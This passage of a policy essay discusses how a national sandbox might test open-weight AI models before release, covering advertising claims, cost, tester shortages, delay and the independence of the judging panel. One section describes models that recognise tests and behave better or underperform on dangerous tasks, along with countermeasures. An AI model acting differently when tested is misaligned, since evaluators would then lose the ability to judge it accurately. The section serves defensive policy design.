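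Developers should not advertise admission as approval. Some investors probably treated a place in the FCA's sandbox that way. Alder could say that the institute tested a named version on a certain date, but would have to link to the results. This rule conflicts with the previous one, because published scores are good advertising. Anyone who modifies the model can also repeat the claim about a version the institute never tested. Hosting sites could help by removing the test label from altered copies.

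Applicants should disclose refusals by other authorities. This rule responds more to a fear that firms will shop for lenient sandboxes than to recorded cases, but it adds almost no burden. Alder would have to list every authority that had refused, suspended or restricted the model, along with any application it had withdrawn, because a firm that expects a refusal can withdraw first. A dishonest developer could still rename the model or apply through another company. Authorities would therefore need to share information, and Conner lists as an open question whether the American framework allows models to be shared with foreign governments.

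### Who pays, and who can keep up

Testing Alder's model would cost $3 million before salaries if the institute spent $1 million, the minimum budget of OpenAI's hypothetical attacker, on attacking it and each of two public models. But the institute would need to attack the public models only once per round of applications, so with ten applicants the cost would fall to $1.2 million each. The state could pay for small developers and charge large ones, as the draft EU rules would allow for sandboxes.

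Qualified testers may be harder to find than money. CAISI, the American testing body, is widely considered understaffed, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for compulsory vetting of frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, at least while there are only about five frontier laboratories. That advantage would shrink if the rule also covered dozens of companies that publish weights, so the threshold for coverage has to be high.

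Delay hurts small developers most, since a large company has income from other products. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* defends the government's decision to leave open models out of its review, and objects to sending every downloadable model through a federal queue. This is a good argument against testing everything. The federal agency NTIA had earlier recommended that the government define which models need testing before wide release, and Alder's country could do so with a one-week screening. A model far behind the public ones in general ability would go straight to publication, unless its developer had trained it specifically in biology or hacking.

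The screening would not help a developer whose model is ahead of the best public weights. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) criticises this effect, and notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it trailed closed models. The criticism is fair, because a rule that compares each model with the best public weights makes careful developers wait for careless ones. The panel could reduce the unfairness by holding a model back only when it leads in dangerous skills, not harmless ones such as translation.

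### Models that behave differently under test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, or perform worse than it can on a dangerous task. Thinking Machines had Apollo Research check Inkling for awareness of tests, among other warning signs. Sealed testing partly avoids the problem because testers retrain the model to succeed at hacking and biology, which should bring out any ability it had held back. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also look for signs that it distinguishes tests from real requests.

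The hosted stage provides another check because real users write differently from testers. If the model misbehaves twice as often with the public as it did in the institute's tests, the panel could send it back to sealed testing. These checks would not reliably catch behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, so if a model often recognises tests, the panel should treat a clean result as weaker evidence and require a larger safety margin.

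### Keeping the panel independent

Closed-model companies stand to benefit if regulators examine open models more strictly, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out. They could lobby for a low threshold or supply the experts who write the tests. Applying the same tests to closed models would remove much of this advantage. A government that wants a national champion in open AI may instead press the panel to approve a model, and a testing institute that depends on developers for access may avoid offending them.

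Alder's sandbox separates the people who advise the company from those who judge it, because officials who have spent months helping a firm tend to want it to succeed. The institute would also choose the outside testers and pay them from a common fund, so no tester would depend on one developer for its next contract. Panel members could serve a single fixed term and wait two years before working for a company they had judged. However, few people understand these models, and many of them have worked for the leading laboratories or hope to.
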